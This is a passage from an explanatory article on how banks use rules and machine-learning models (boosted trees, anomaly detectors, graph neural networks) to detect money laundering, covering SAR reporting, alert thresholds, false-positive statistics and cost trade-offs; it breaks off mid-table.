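# Machine learning for detecting money laundering when launderers adapt and supervisors require explanations

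## How banks watch for money laundering

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds so that they appear to have a lawful source. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime gives the example of a drug trafficker who buys a restaurant and mixes drug profits with its takings, so that all of the money looks like income from meals. Most countries require banks to look for signs of laundering by their customers and report suspicions to the authorities. The job is too large for people alone, so banks use software to check customers' transactions. A growing share of this software uses machine learning to work out from past data which patterns of behaviour deserve attention.

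The Council of the EU follows the usual description of laundering, which has three main stages. In placement, criminal money enters the financial system, for instance as cash paid into an account. In layering, launderers move and convert the money through transfers, loans or false invoices until its origin is hard to trace. In integration, the money returns to the ordinary economy, for instance through the purchase of a house. Real cases often follow this sequence less neatly, and UNODC notes that stages can merge, repeat or be skipped, as when "money mules" (people who pass other people's money through their own accounts) deposit cash that then goes to a shell company as a supposed fee.

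UNODC estimates that 2 to 5% of world GDP, or $800 billion to $2 trillion, is laundered each year, but warns that secrecy makes any total hard to estimate. The authorities seem to catch very little of it. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a study co-written by staff of the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, cites an estimate that efforts against laundering succeed in as few as 0.2% of cases.

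Banks have the duty to watch for money laundering because they see the payments and know something about the people making them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) summarises these as requiring a bank to know who its customers are and how risky they are, and to monitor and report suspicious behaviour. Jensen and Iosifidis deliberately leave "suspicious" vague because the standards do. In the United States, the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

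### From payment to report

Suppose $60,000 arrives in a schoolteacher's account that has only ever received her salary and paid household bills. The bank's systems record the amount, the time and the sending account, and they also hold what the bank knows about her, such as her occupation and the activity it expects from her. The bank runs its checks only after the money reaches her account. Banks in the Netherlands monitor transactions this way, according to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper drawing on its members' experience.

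Transaction monitoring, the bank's continuing check for signs of laundering, then applies rules, a model or both. A rule is a fixed condition. The Dutch paper's example is an alert on any cash deposit above €10,000. A model instead combines many features, meaning numerical summaries of behaviour such as the total cash a customer paid in over three months. Jensen and Iosifidis write the task as estimating a probability:

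F(x) = P(y = 1 | x)

Here x stands for the features of a transaction, and y = 1 means that the bank should report it. The system raises an alert, a flag that someone must review, when F(x) reaches a chosen cut-off ε. The same formula works for accounts and customers, and banks often prefer to apply it at those levels because a single transaction seldom reveals much. For example, a $60,000 transfer is unremarkable for a property developer but very unusual for this teacher.

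Banks can use a model in two ways. It can score every customer and raise alerts itself, or it can score the alerts that the old rules produce and close the least likely ones before any person sees them. The Dutch paper calls the second use noise reduction or triage, and it means that a model can also be the reason nobody reviewed an alert. Alerts can also come from people, such as a cashier who notices something odd or police who send an inquiry.

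An analyst now opens the teacher's alert. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for American bank examiners, the analyst should compare the payment with the customer's file and with outside sources. (The FFIEC is the council through which US bank regulators agree on common examination standards.) The analyst may find a harmless explanation, such as the inheritances, gifts and property sales mentioned in the manual. If the teacher's aunt has died and the sender is a probate lawyer, the analyst closes the alert and records why.

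If suspicion remains, the case goes to a person or committee with authority to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). American banks must file a SAR on transactions totalling $5,000 or more when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that, for example, the money may involve laundering or the payment has no apparent lawful purpose. They have 30 days to file, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect, counted from when a review gives grounds for suspicion. This may be well after the software flagged the activity. The bank must write a narrative explaining what made the activity suspicious, but it does not have to establish what crime took place, which is the police's job. Banks therefore had to explain their suspicions long before they used machine learning. An analyst cannot write the narrative from a score of 0.97 alone.

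The report goes to the national financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects such reports, adds information from other sources and passes those that look serious to the police or other investigators. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file.

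A machine learning model that learns from past cases needs to know which ones involved money laundering, and the bank seldom finds out. As a substitute, it uses whether an analyst escalated the case, whether the bank filed a SAR, or whether it ended the customer relationship. The Dutch Banking Association acknowledges that none of these is a gold standard, and Östman and colleagues point out that SARs often contain unverified suspicions. A model trained on these substitutes mainly learns to agree with earlier analysts. It is also limited to the transactions that its own bank observes. The teacher's bank, for example, can't see what happened to the $60,000 before it left the sending bank.

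### Legal thresholds and private ones

This system uses two kinds of threshold. The law sets the first kind, which is public. An American bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, on a form called a currency transaction report. Launderers can try to avoid this report by splitting a large sum into smaller transactions, which is called structuring or smurfing. Structuring is itself a ground for a SAR, but a transaction's being near the threshold is not enough to require one. Guidance that US regulators issued in October 2025, summarised in NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), requires a SAR only if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the cash report.

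Legal thresholds can change, but the changes are public. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the US Treasury was considering higher limits for both cash reports and SARs. A temporary order requires money services businesses (such as money transmitters and currency exchangers) in some areas along the south-western border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

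The second kind is the bank's own alert threshold, the point at which its software flags something for review. Each bank sets its own thresholds and keeps them secret from customers. The FFIEC manual says they should differ from the legal threshold, and notes that a filter that flags only cash totals above $10,000 in a day would miss the most common forms of structuring. It also tells banks to limit access to their monitoring systems and to document their thresholds well enough to explain them to an examiner.

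Someone who discovers a bank's secret rule about cash deposits learns the amount that triggers an alert. A machine learning model instead applies a threshold to a score based on many features, so an amount that triggers an alert for one customer may not trigger one for another. This makes the threshold harder to guess, but it also makes it harder for the bank to explain why a particular customer crossed it.

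### What a bank may not tell its customer

Secrecy is strictest around the report itself. Under US law, nobody at a bank may tell a person involved in a transaction that the bank has filed a SAR about it. A customer who knew could move the money or destroy records before investigators arrived. The ban also covers any information that would reveal a report, and the FFIEC manual extends it to revealing that no report exists. If the schoolteacher asks whether her bank reported her, it cannot tell her that it did not, because customers who were refused the same answer could then infer that they had been reported. A recital of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which the Dutch paper quotes, similarly says that giving people access to information about reports on them "would seriously undermine" the fight against laundering.

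The ban is narrower than many banks have assumed. In September 2026, FinCEN and four other federal agencies set out its limits in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Monthly Deposits* (2026) that a bank may discuss the facts and transactions behind a report as long as it does not reveal the report. For example, the bank may ask the teacher where the $60,000 came from, or tell a customer that an account restriction may relate to suspected fraud. The statement changed no legal requirement, but it encourages banks to tell customers more than they are used to telling them.

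### What the four parties want

A bank wants to satisfy its supervisor at a cost it can afford, and it can err by reporting too little or too much. Missed reports can bring penalties. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed $125 million on UBS Financial Services, a broker-dealer subject to the same act, for wilful violations. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes this as the largest such penalty on a broker-dealer. Unnecessary alerts and reports take up analysts' time and try customers' patience. The law favours reporting, because it protects American banks from civil suits over the SARs they file but gives them no comparable protection when they don't file. The FFIEC manual eases this pressure a little, and makes a written record of the bank's reasons its best defence. It calls the decision to file inherently subjective, and tells examiners not to criticise a bank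 that followed its own procedures and decided against filing, unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

The supervisor, the authority that examines the bank, wants evidence that the monitoring works. It cannot recheck every decision, and American agencies accept that no bank will detect all illicit transactions that pass through it. So examiners look mostly at the process, including how the bank chose its thresholds, whether someone independent tested the system, and whether the files record why analysts closed cases. This review is easier when the system's behaviour is easy to describe.

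Launderers want their money to arrive and their accounts to stay open. They change their methods to avoid detection and deliberately imitate normal customers, which Östman and colleagues consider among the main difficulties of detecting them. Launderers can learn something about whether a bank suspects them when it asks a question or closes an account. They learn less from hearing nothing, because a bank can file a report and keep the account open, sometimes at the request of the police.

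Nearly all customers are innocent and want their payments to go through without being questioned. They also want equal treatment, but the Dutch Banking Association acknowledges that close attention to cross-border payments may produce more alerts on non-native clients than on native ones. When a bank restricts an innocent customer's account, the customer will want to know why. A launderer would ask too, and the bank often cannot yet tell which kind of customer it is dealing with.

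### Counting the hits and the misses

Any decision to flag or not to flag has four possible outcomes.

| | Actual laundering | Innocent activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Hit (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Not flagged** | Miss (false negative) | Correctly left alone (true negative) |

Recall is the share of actual laundering that the system flags, calculated from the left-hand column. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual laundering, calculated from the top row. Lowering the alert threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision, because the system flags more launderers but also many more people like the teacher.

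The false-positive rate, in the statistical sense, is the share of innocent customers or transactions that the system flags. The banking industry mostly uses the phrase to mean the share of alerts that analysts close without a report, which "unfounded-alert share" describes more clearly. The two figures can differ greatly. If a bank flags only 1% of its innocent customers, its analysts may still close nine in ten alerts without a report, because innocent customers so greatly outnumber launderers. Jensen and Iosifidis use the industry's definition when they write that over 98% of alerts can be false positives.

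All of these numbers are less reliable than the table suggests. An analyst may close an alert on a real launderer or report an innocent customer, so the unfounded-alert share only approximates the share of alerts that are false. Recall is even less reliable, because nobody knows how much laundering the bank missed. The Dutch paper recommends estimating it by having analysts investigate a sample of customers who scored below the threshold, but notes that such samples tend to be small and the reviews often cursory. In practice, banks measure recall against "investigation-worthy" cases, mainly ones that people have already found suspicious, so the figure leaves out launderers who fooled both the software and the analysts.

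Explanations could improve or worsen these numbers. An analyst who can see why the software flagged the teacher will clear her faster, and a supervisor who can see what a model relies on may notice a kind of laundering it would miss. But a launderer who learned the same things could use them to avoid detection. The Dutch Banking Association's answer is to give detailed explanations to analysts, the bank's own risk managers and supervisors, and much less to customers, reasoning that full disclosure could help criminals evade the controls. This may not be enough, because information can leak and launderers can infer some of it from how a bank behaves. A duty to explain might also lead banks to choose simpler models, whose workings outsiders can guess without a leak. The central question is whether having to explain alerts makes the system easier to evade.

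## Why most alerts are false, and what they cost

Launderers are so rare among a bank's customers that most alerts can be false even when the software seldom flags an innocent person. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large this effect is. Let p be the share of customers who launder money, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then:

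precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of all customers who both launder money and trigger an alert. The bottom is that share plus the share of all customers who are innocent but trigger an alert.

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 0.1%, or 1,000, launder money, and its detection system has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 2%. (These numbers are illustrative, because no bank knows what share of its customers launder money.) The system flags 700 launderers and 19,980 of the 999,000 innocent customers, so its precision is 700 / 20,680, or 3.4%. The table compares this with a system that has the same recall but a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

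| | False-positive rate 2% | False-positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers flagged | 700 | 700 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| Innocent customers flagged per launderer | 28.5 | 7.1 |

Even if the first system caught all 1,000 launderers, its precision would rise only to 4.8%. For half of its alerts to be correct at a recall of 70%, the bank would need a false-positive rate of 0.07%, which means flagging about one innocent customer in 1,400.

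Precision also depends heavily on p. If 1% of customers laundered money instead of 0.1%, the first system's precision would be 26% with no change to the software. This is why Govind Nair, in INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), advises banks to divide customers into similar groups and estimate the risk in each before interpreting an alert.

A tip from the authorities has a similar effect, because the bank starts with a case that is more likely to involve laundering. *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime*, an article from the consultancy McKinsey (Murphy, Robu and Steinert, 2020), reports that 95% of American investigations that respond to FinCEN's information-sharing requests yield positive results, compared with under 2% of alerts without a tangible lead.

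Banks report only a small share of the customers they rate high-risk. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking group, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018, each with about $50 billion or more in assets. Together, they rated about 2.36 million customers high-risk. The median bank filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) on roughly 6% of its high-risk customers in 2017.

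### Where the 95% figure comes from

Articles about transaction monitoring commonly say that 90, 95 or 98% of alerts are "false positives", the industry's term for unfounded alerts. Some of these figures come from bank data, but many are repeated from earlier claims.

The 98% figure has the weakest support. The "over 98%" in Jensen and Iosifidis's academic review comes from McKinsey's *Network analytics and the fight against money laundering*, which gives no source for it. The consultant Joshua Fruth also gave no source when he wrote, in Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018), that banks close over 95% of alerts at the first review and that about 98% of alerts never lead to a SAR. His article recommends replacing the usual detection rules.

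Some versions of the figure may also count alerts as false when they led to SARs that the authorities didn't act on. Murphy and colleagues say that more than 90% of alerts at most banks are false, and that 80 to 90% of the resulting SARs lead to no action. If one alert in ten becomes a SAR and the authorities act on 10 to 20% of those, then only 1 or 2% of alerts lead to action. The article gives this figure too, but the other 98 or 99% include alerts that became SARs as well as alerts that banks closed.

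The lower figures have circulated in the same way. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post for the software vendor DataVisor, attributes a figure of 90 to 95% to the accounting firm PwC but does not explain how PwC arrived at it. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, gives the same range as an average. IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive* attributes "up to 95%" to unnamed industry surveys. A similar figure has also been applied to reports instead of alerts, as when AML Intelligence quoted Mijs of the European Banking Federation saying that 90% of SARs are false positives.

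In 2017, 19 banks in a Bank Policy Institute study reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. This suggests that about 96% of alerts were unfounded. The figure is approximate because one SAR can combine several alerts and some SARs begin with a tip from an employee.

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) examined about half a million transfers that had triggered alerts at one unnamed bank over roughly a year. Fewer than 3% of the accounts involved had links to a suspicious activity report (SAR), so over 97% of the alerts were unfounded. Several of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells monitoring software. The paper also cites a false alert rate of 95 to 98% from *Anti-Money Laundering in the EU* (Lannoo and Parlour, 2021), a report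 by the Brussels think tank CEPS.

In the third set, the share of unfounded alerts varies by type of banking. EY (2018) interviewed compliance leaders in late 2017, mostly about European operations. On average, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a SAR, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in markets businesses such as securities trading. The share of unfounded alerts therefore ranged from 86% to 99.8%. The average had hardly changed since EY's 2014 survey, although banks had invested heavily in their systems.

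A figure of about 95% therefore fits large American banks in 2017, but it doesn't apply to every bank. More recent public data are scarce, partly because banks treat the figure as confidential. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) provides artificial data modelled on alerts at the Danish bank Spar Nord. About 17% of the artificial alerts led to a report, but according to the paper, the bank's real share may be different.

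### What a closed alert or a SAR proves

All these figures measure analysts' decisions, not actual laundering. An analyst who closes an alert has found an acceptable explanation or too little evidence, and a competent launderer will try to supply one. A report does not prove laundering either, and the Bank Policy Institute stresses that SARs "are not reflections of guilt".

Even careful investigation by the bank does not settle whether a case involved laundering. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* used transactions from DNB, Norway's largest financial group, that the bank's compliance team had labelled normal or suspicious. The team had investigated the suspicious cases thoroughly and reported most of them, but the data did not show which ones involved laundering.

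The unfounded-alert share can be misleading, as the illustrative bank shows. Suppose its analysts wrongly close 20% of the 700 alerts on launderers and wrongly report 2% of the 19,980 alerts on innocent customers. They would file about 960 SARs, 560 on launderers and 400 on innocent customers. The bank would record an unfounded-alert share of 95.4%, close to the true share of false alerts, 96.6%. But 42% of its SARs would be about innocent customers, and its analysts would have closed 140 alerts on launderers.

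Banks also use related models to rate customers' overall risk, and there is evidence that these models err in both directions. Murphy and colleagues describe an expert review of one such model at a large North American bank. For every 100 customers the model had rated high-risk, the experts moved 72 to a lower category and raised 57 others to high-risk.

### How many reports the authorities receive and use

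American institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day, along with 20.5 million cash reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* cites FinCEN's figure of 4.8 million SARs for fiscal 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) reports 4.1 million for calendar 2025, up 8% from 2024. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million of these. The fiscal-year and calendar-year totals are evidently counted differently, so comparing them would not show a trend.

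Investigators search these reports often. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* notes that searches of the data FinCEN collects under the Bank Secrecy Act exceeded 63.9 million in fiscal 2025, and that 90% of the partners FinCEN surveyed called the data valuable. IRS criminal investigators checked 94% of their cases against the data that year, according to the agency's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that a main subject had links to SARs in nearly 80% of their investigations.

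The banks' own figures suggest much less use. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, banks that kept records reported that a median of 4% of their SARs led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Both sets of figures can be true because the IRS counts cases in which investigators consulted reports, while the banks count reports that prompted investigators to contact them. Investigators can search the database in nearly every case and still find no use for most of its millions of reports.

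The 4% probably understates how useful SARs are, because investigators can read a report without telling the bank. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). More than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These users most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding existing cases. But counting searches doesn't measure how often a SAR changed the outcome of a case, and Murphy and colleagues argue that investigators often search the reports to support cases they already have.

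European figures look closer to the American banks' account. Lannoo and Parlour cite Europol figures showing that the authorities investigated only 10% of the 1.1 million reports filed across the EU in 2019, and that confiscations recover about 1.1% of criminal profits. According to more recent figures in IT Brief UK, the Dutch authorities identified under 3.5% of the 3.48 million reports they received in 2024 as suspicious, France's intelligence unit considered about 5% of its reports actionable, and German law enforcement investigated 15%. These percentages can't be used to rank the three countries, because each measures a different step. They also depend on both the number of investigators a country employs and the quality of the banks' reports.

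### What monitoring costs banks

The 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules. Some used more than 20 computer systems. Dividing the spending by the number of alerts gives $150 per alert, but this overstates the cost of a review because the total also covers work such as checking identities and filing cash reports. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and the institute wanted the rules changed.

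The GAO estimated that 11 banks and credit unions each spent between about $14,000 and about $21 million on direct compliance costs in 2018. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest institutions and under 1% at each of the three largest. Reporting suspicious and other activity accounted for 28% of compliance costs on average, slightly less than verifying customers' identities. The GAO warns that its sample does not represent American banks in general.

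Much of the labour goes into initial reviews. At the institutions EY surveyed, 67% of investigators did these reviews, 22% did more detailed investigations and 7% filed reports. The industry association Finance Finland estimates that preventing money laundering in Finland costs up to €100 million and takes hundreds of full-time work years annually. Finnish banks reported more than 10,000 suspicious transactions in 2019, but the association says very few led to a criminal investigation or charges.

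### What false alerts cost customers

A false alert has little or no effect on most customers, because the analyst closes it without contacting them. Others have to answer questions or wait for a payment, and some lose access to their accounts. The schoolteacher with the inheritance might have to postpone buying a house while her bank checks where the money came from. If the illustrative bank closed every account its analysts reported, it would close 400 accounts belonging to innocent customers and 560 belonging to launderers.

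Some customers trigger alerts repeatedly. Jensen and colleagues sampled 20,000 real alerts on private customers from Spar Nord's records for 2020 and 2021, and a little over 300 customers had more than four alerts each. Alerts also rose around New Year's Eve because of end-of-year financial activity, so the time of year can make customers look unusual.

Banks can also avoid the expense of monitoring by refusing certain kinds of business. The GAO found that the banks it studied limited higher-risk activities to manage their compliance costs. *Fighting criminal money*, from the Spanish banking association AEB, says that developing countries are losing correspondent banking, the service through which their banks make payments abroad, because international banks fear the legal risks. Such decisions can affect people who have never triggered an alert. Innocent customers who lose accounts because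 of monitoring are hard to count, since a bank is not allowed to reveal whether it filed a SAR on someone.

False alerts can affect some customers more than others even when the bank's overall figures look acceptable. The same bank can illustrate the Dutch Banking Association's concern about cross-border payments and non-native clients. Suppose that 100,000 of its million customers regularly send money abroad, and that they launder money at the same 0.1% rate as everyone else. The system flags 6% of the innocent customers in this group and 1.6% of the others. The bank still has 19,980 false alerts and an overall precision of 3.4%. But an innocent customer who sends money abroad is almost four times as likely to trigger an alert, and only 1.2% of the alerts in this group are correct, compared with 4.3% in the rest. The bank would see the difference only if it calculated error rates for each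 group.

### How false alerts weaken detection

A launderer gets caught only if the software raises an alert and the analyst then recognises the laundering. The recall of the whole process is the software's recall multiplied by the analysts'. If analysts recognise 90% of the 700 launderers the software flags at the illustrative bank, the bank reports 630. If long queues of false alerts make them hurried or inattentive and they recognise only 60%, it reports 420. With software that has a lower recall of 65% but gives analysts enough time to return to 90%, the bank would report 585.

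It is less clear how much attention real analysts lose. PwC's *EMEA AML Survey 2024* found that British institutions still struggled with large numbers of false alerts and with backlogs. A backlog causes delay, which gives a launderer more time to move the money, but it does not prove that analysts make more mistakes.

Fear of punishment also increases the number of alerts and reports. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate in January 2018, argued that bank examiners judge large banks by numbers they can check, such as how many alerts and SARs they produce, without considering whether the reports help the police. A bank under this pressure has reason to file defensively, reporting a customer mainly to protect itself.

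In his INFORMS article, Nair draws on a statement by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, to describe a similar pressure on banks to report activity whenever a warning sign appears and they cannot fully verify that the transaction is legitimate. This puts the burden of proof on customers, and many innocent ones could never meet it. The group also complains that banks must show they are adding new warning signs even when their own data suggest these will find almost nothing.

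Most people who make this complaint speak for banks, which would save money by reporting less. Law enforcement agencies told the GAO they generally feared losing useful intelligence if higher legal thresholds reduced the number of reports. Banks do have an incentive to file defensively, but there is no reliable count of how many SARs result from it.

### Whether the false alerts are worth their cost

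A defender of the present system can reply that a false alert wastes an analyst's time, while a missed case may leave a trafficking ring in business. A high share of false alerts would then be a reasonable price to pay. This can be tested with two quantities: c, the cost of reviewing an alert, and M, the harm that society avoids when the bank catches a launderer. Reviewing the alerts is worthwhile if

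precision × M > c, or equivalently M / c > 1 / precision

At a precision of 3.4%, reviewing alerts is worthwhile if the harm prevented by catching a launderer (M) is at least about 30 times the cost of a review (c). If a review costs $100, the threshold is about $3,000. Serious laundering cases will easily exceed this, so the fact that 95% of alerts are unfounded does not by itself prove that monitoring is wasteful.

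The argument is weaker for raising still more alerts. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold, which raises recall from 70% to 75% and the false-positive rate from 2% to 4%. It catches 50 more launderers but has to review 20,030 more alerts, or about 400 for each additional launderer. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if catching each additional launderer prevents at least $40,000 of harm. This is easy to miss if the bank looks only at the average over all alerts, which is still just 54 per launderer caught.

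Catching a launderer also prevents little harm if nobody acts on the report. If the authorities investigate only one report in ten, as in the Europol figures, and the other nine achieve nothing, the harm required to justify the alerts rises tenfold, to about $30,000 on average and $400,000 for the additional cases. These figures are probably too high, because investigators may choose the strongest reports and return to others later. Including the cost to customers would raise them, however. If each false alert costs an innocent customer $50 in time and trouble, the additional alerts cost customers about $20,000 for every extra launderer caught.

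A bank pays to review alerts and faces penalties for missed cases, but it doesn't bear most of the harm to innocent customers, and a suspicious activity report can protect it from a penalty even if no investigator reads it. So a number of alerts that makes sense for the bank may be too high for society.

The reply also considers only two options, raising an alert or not raising one. A bank that cut its false-positive rate from 2% to 0.5% while still flagging the same 700 launderers would avoid 14,985 reviews, saving about $1.5 million at $100 per review. That would be an improvement however much harm a missed case does, and developers claim this kind of gain for machine learning.

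## How the models score transactions, and how well they do

The four main kinds of detection software available to banks are fixed rules, boosted decision trees, anomaly detectors and graph neural networks. They use different information about customers and pick up different forms of laundering. The Dutch Banking Association recommends combining several, because no single approach covers every risk.

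### Fixed rules

A rule checks one or two facts about a customer's transactions and returns yes or no. This works for laundering that has only a few known signs. The association gives basic structuring as an example, because repeated cash deposits over a short period are easy to describe in advance. Rules work less well against VAT carousel fraud, in which linked companies trade goods across borders to pocket or reclaim tax that nobody paid. This fraud has many signs, most of them weak, and a bank that alerted on each one separately would flag many honest traders.

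Experts can write rules with several conditions, but they have to update them by hand as customers and launderers change. Sophisticated launderers can also easily get round simple rules, according to *Finding Money Launderers Using Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Johannessen and Jullum, 2023). A simple rule also can't rank its alerts, so a customer who exceeds the limit by €1 triggers the same alert as one who exceeds it by €1 million.

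### Boosted decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. For example, a tree might ask whether an account passes on more than 90% of its incoming money within two days, and then whether the account is less than three months old. If both answers are yes, it adds 0.8 to the customer's score. Gradient boosting builds many such trees in sequence and trains each new one to reduce the errors that the earlier ones left. The final score is

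F(x) = σ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x))

where f₁(x) is the number from the first tree for a customer with features x, K is the number of trees, and σ is a function that turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

*Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of this kind, built on data from the Norwegian bank DNB. Of the 1,767 variables describing each transaction, 1,716 summarised the sender's and receiver's activity over the previous two months, such as the largest and total amounts in each of more than 100 currencies. The rest covered the transaction itself, the background of both parties, and whether earlier alerts on them had led to a report.

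Boosted trees can detect combinations of signs that would mean little individually. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Singaporean bank OCBC uses to find money mules. Its 280 features include the ratio of incoming to outgoing money and a comparison of the past week's activity with the past 180 days. A new account, a burst of activity and a balance that always returns to zero could each be innocent, but the model can learn that together they are suspicious.

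The trees can use only what the features describe. If money passes through five accounts, a model that looks at one customer at a time will miss the chain unless someone has built a feature to capture it. OCBC has some features of this kind, such as a count of how many of a customer's connections the bank has already reported, but someone has to think of each one beforehand.

### Anomaly detection

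Rules and boosted trees both depend on people who already know what laundering looks like. Experts write the rules, and analysts' past decisions train the trees. An anomaly detector takes similar features but needs no past cases, because it measures how unusual each customer is.

One method, the isolation forest, repeatedly divides customers at random, for example into those who make more or fewer than 12 transfers a month, until each customer is alone in a group. Unusual customers end up alone after fewer divisions, which gives them a higher score. Another method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a customer's features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. It learns mostly from ordinary customers, so it reconstructs unusual ones badly. The score is the average squared error over the d features:

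score(x) = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the customer's real value for feature i and x̂ᵢ is the reconstructed value. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study that used this score to pick out 20 high-risk firms from 819,990 in Brazil.

An anomaly detector can find a laundering method that nobody has reported before, if the method shows up in its features. But most unusual behaviour is innocent. The schoolteacher who inherits $60,000 would get a high score, while a shell company that pays similar invoices every month might get a low one. The Dutch paper warns that these models generally produce more false alarms than supervised models, which learn from labelled past cases. In a test on Bitcoin transactions that Jensen and Iosifidis review, all seven anomaly detectors did substantially worse than a supervised model, though Bitcoin payments may differ from bank payments.

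### Graph neural networks

Some laundering is visible only in the connections between accounts. In a scatter-gather scheme, one account sends money through many others to a single destination, and each account in the middle may handle too little to attract attention. A graph neural network takes in the features of every account together with the network of payments between them. It then updates its description of each account using the descriptions of the accounts it deals with, a step called message passing. In one common version, the update for account v is

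h′(v) = φ( W · Σ a(v, u) h(u) )

The sum runs over v itself and every account u connected to it by a payment. The list of numbers h(u) describes u and starts as u's features. The weight a(v, u) depends on how many connections the two accounts have. W is a grid of numbers that the network learns in training, and φ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, h′(v), is the new description of v.

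Suppose each account has a single feature, the share of incoming money that it passes on within a day, and the update takes an average. An account with a harmless 0.10 receives payments from five mule accounts, each at 0.95. Its new value is (0.10 + 5 × 0.95) / 6, or 0.81, so it now looks suspicious because of the accounts that paid it. A second update would bring in information from the accounts that paid the mules, and each later update reaches one step further. After the last one, the network turns each account's description into a probability that the bank should report the account.

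Johannessen and Jullum built such a network for DNB, using a graph with over 5 million nodes (customers and outside accounts) and almost 10 million links. The network learns a separate message function for each combination of node and link types, because a payment between two people means something different from a person's role in a company. The messages also use details of the payments.

The averaging can also hide suspicious payments. If 200 ordinary customers, each with a value of 0.05, also pay the account in the example, its new value falls from 0.81 to 0.07. *SALT-GNN* (2026) identifies this problem in accounts that receive many normal transfers and proposes a network designed to handle it.

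A bank's payment network also covers only the transactions in its own records. Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*, point out that a scheme spread over two institutions can look normal within each one. They tested a way for institutions to find such schemes without showing each other their payment networks, using over 200 million accounts from Alipay and a Chinese online bank. Most banks have no such arrangement, so their graph networks have data on only part of a scheme that spans several institutions.

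It isn't clear that graph networks beat simpler models. In the best-known test on real Bitcoin transactions, which Jensen and Iosifidis review, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) outperformed the graph network. Dutch banks use graph methods mainly to produce features for other models, so they can keep a boosted-tree model and still give it some information about the transaction network.

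### How past reports preserve old blind spots

Supervised models, including most graph networks that banks have tested, need examples of both launderers and innocent customers, which come from the bank's own history. The old rules flagged some customers, analysts reviewed only those, and the bank reported some of them. The reported customers become the examples of laundering, and nearly everyone else becomes an example of innocence, including launderers the rules never flagged.

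Studies on real data mostly accept this. Jullum and colleagues took a random selection of transactions that nobody had investigated and treated them as legitimate. Johannessen and Jullum assumed that DNB's unreported customers were innocent, but acknowledged that some might not be. *DELATOR* (2022) tested a graph network at Brazil's Inter Bank, and its positive cases were the customers the bank's own team had reported, about two in every 100,000.

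The effect is easiest to see in a formula. For customers with features x, let L(x) be the share who launder money, a(x) the share of those launderers that the old system flagged, and b(x) the share of flagged launderers that analysts reported. Leaving aside innocent customers whom the bank reported by mistake, a model trained on this history learns

learned score = L(x) · a(x) · b(x)

If the old system never flagged a certain kind of laundering, a(x) and the learned score are both zero for it, however common it is. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't raise the score.

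Suppose a bank has 1,000 launderers, half of whom use cash deposits and half of whom use chains of transfers. For each group, 4,500 innocent customers behave similarly. The bank's old rules focus mainly on cash.

| | Cash deposits | Chains of transfers |
|---|---|---|
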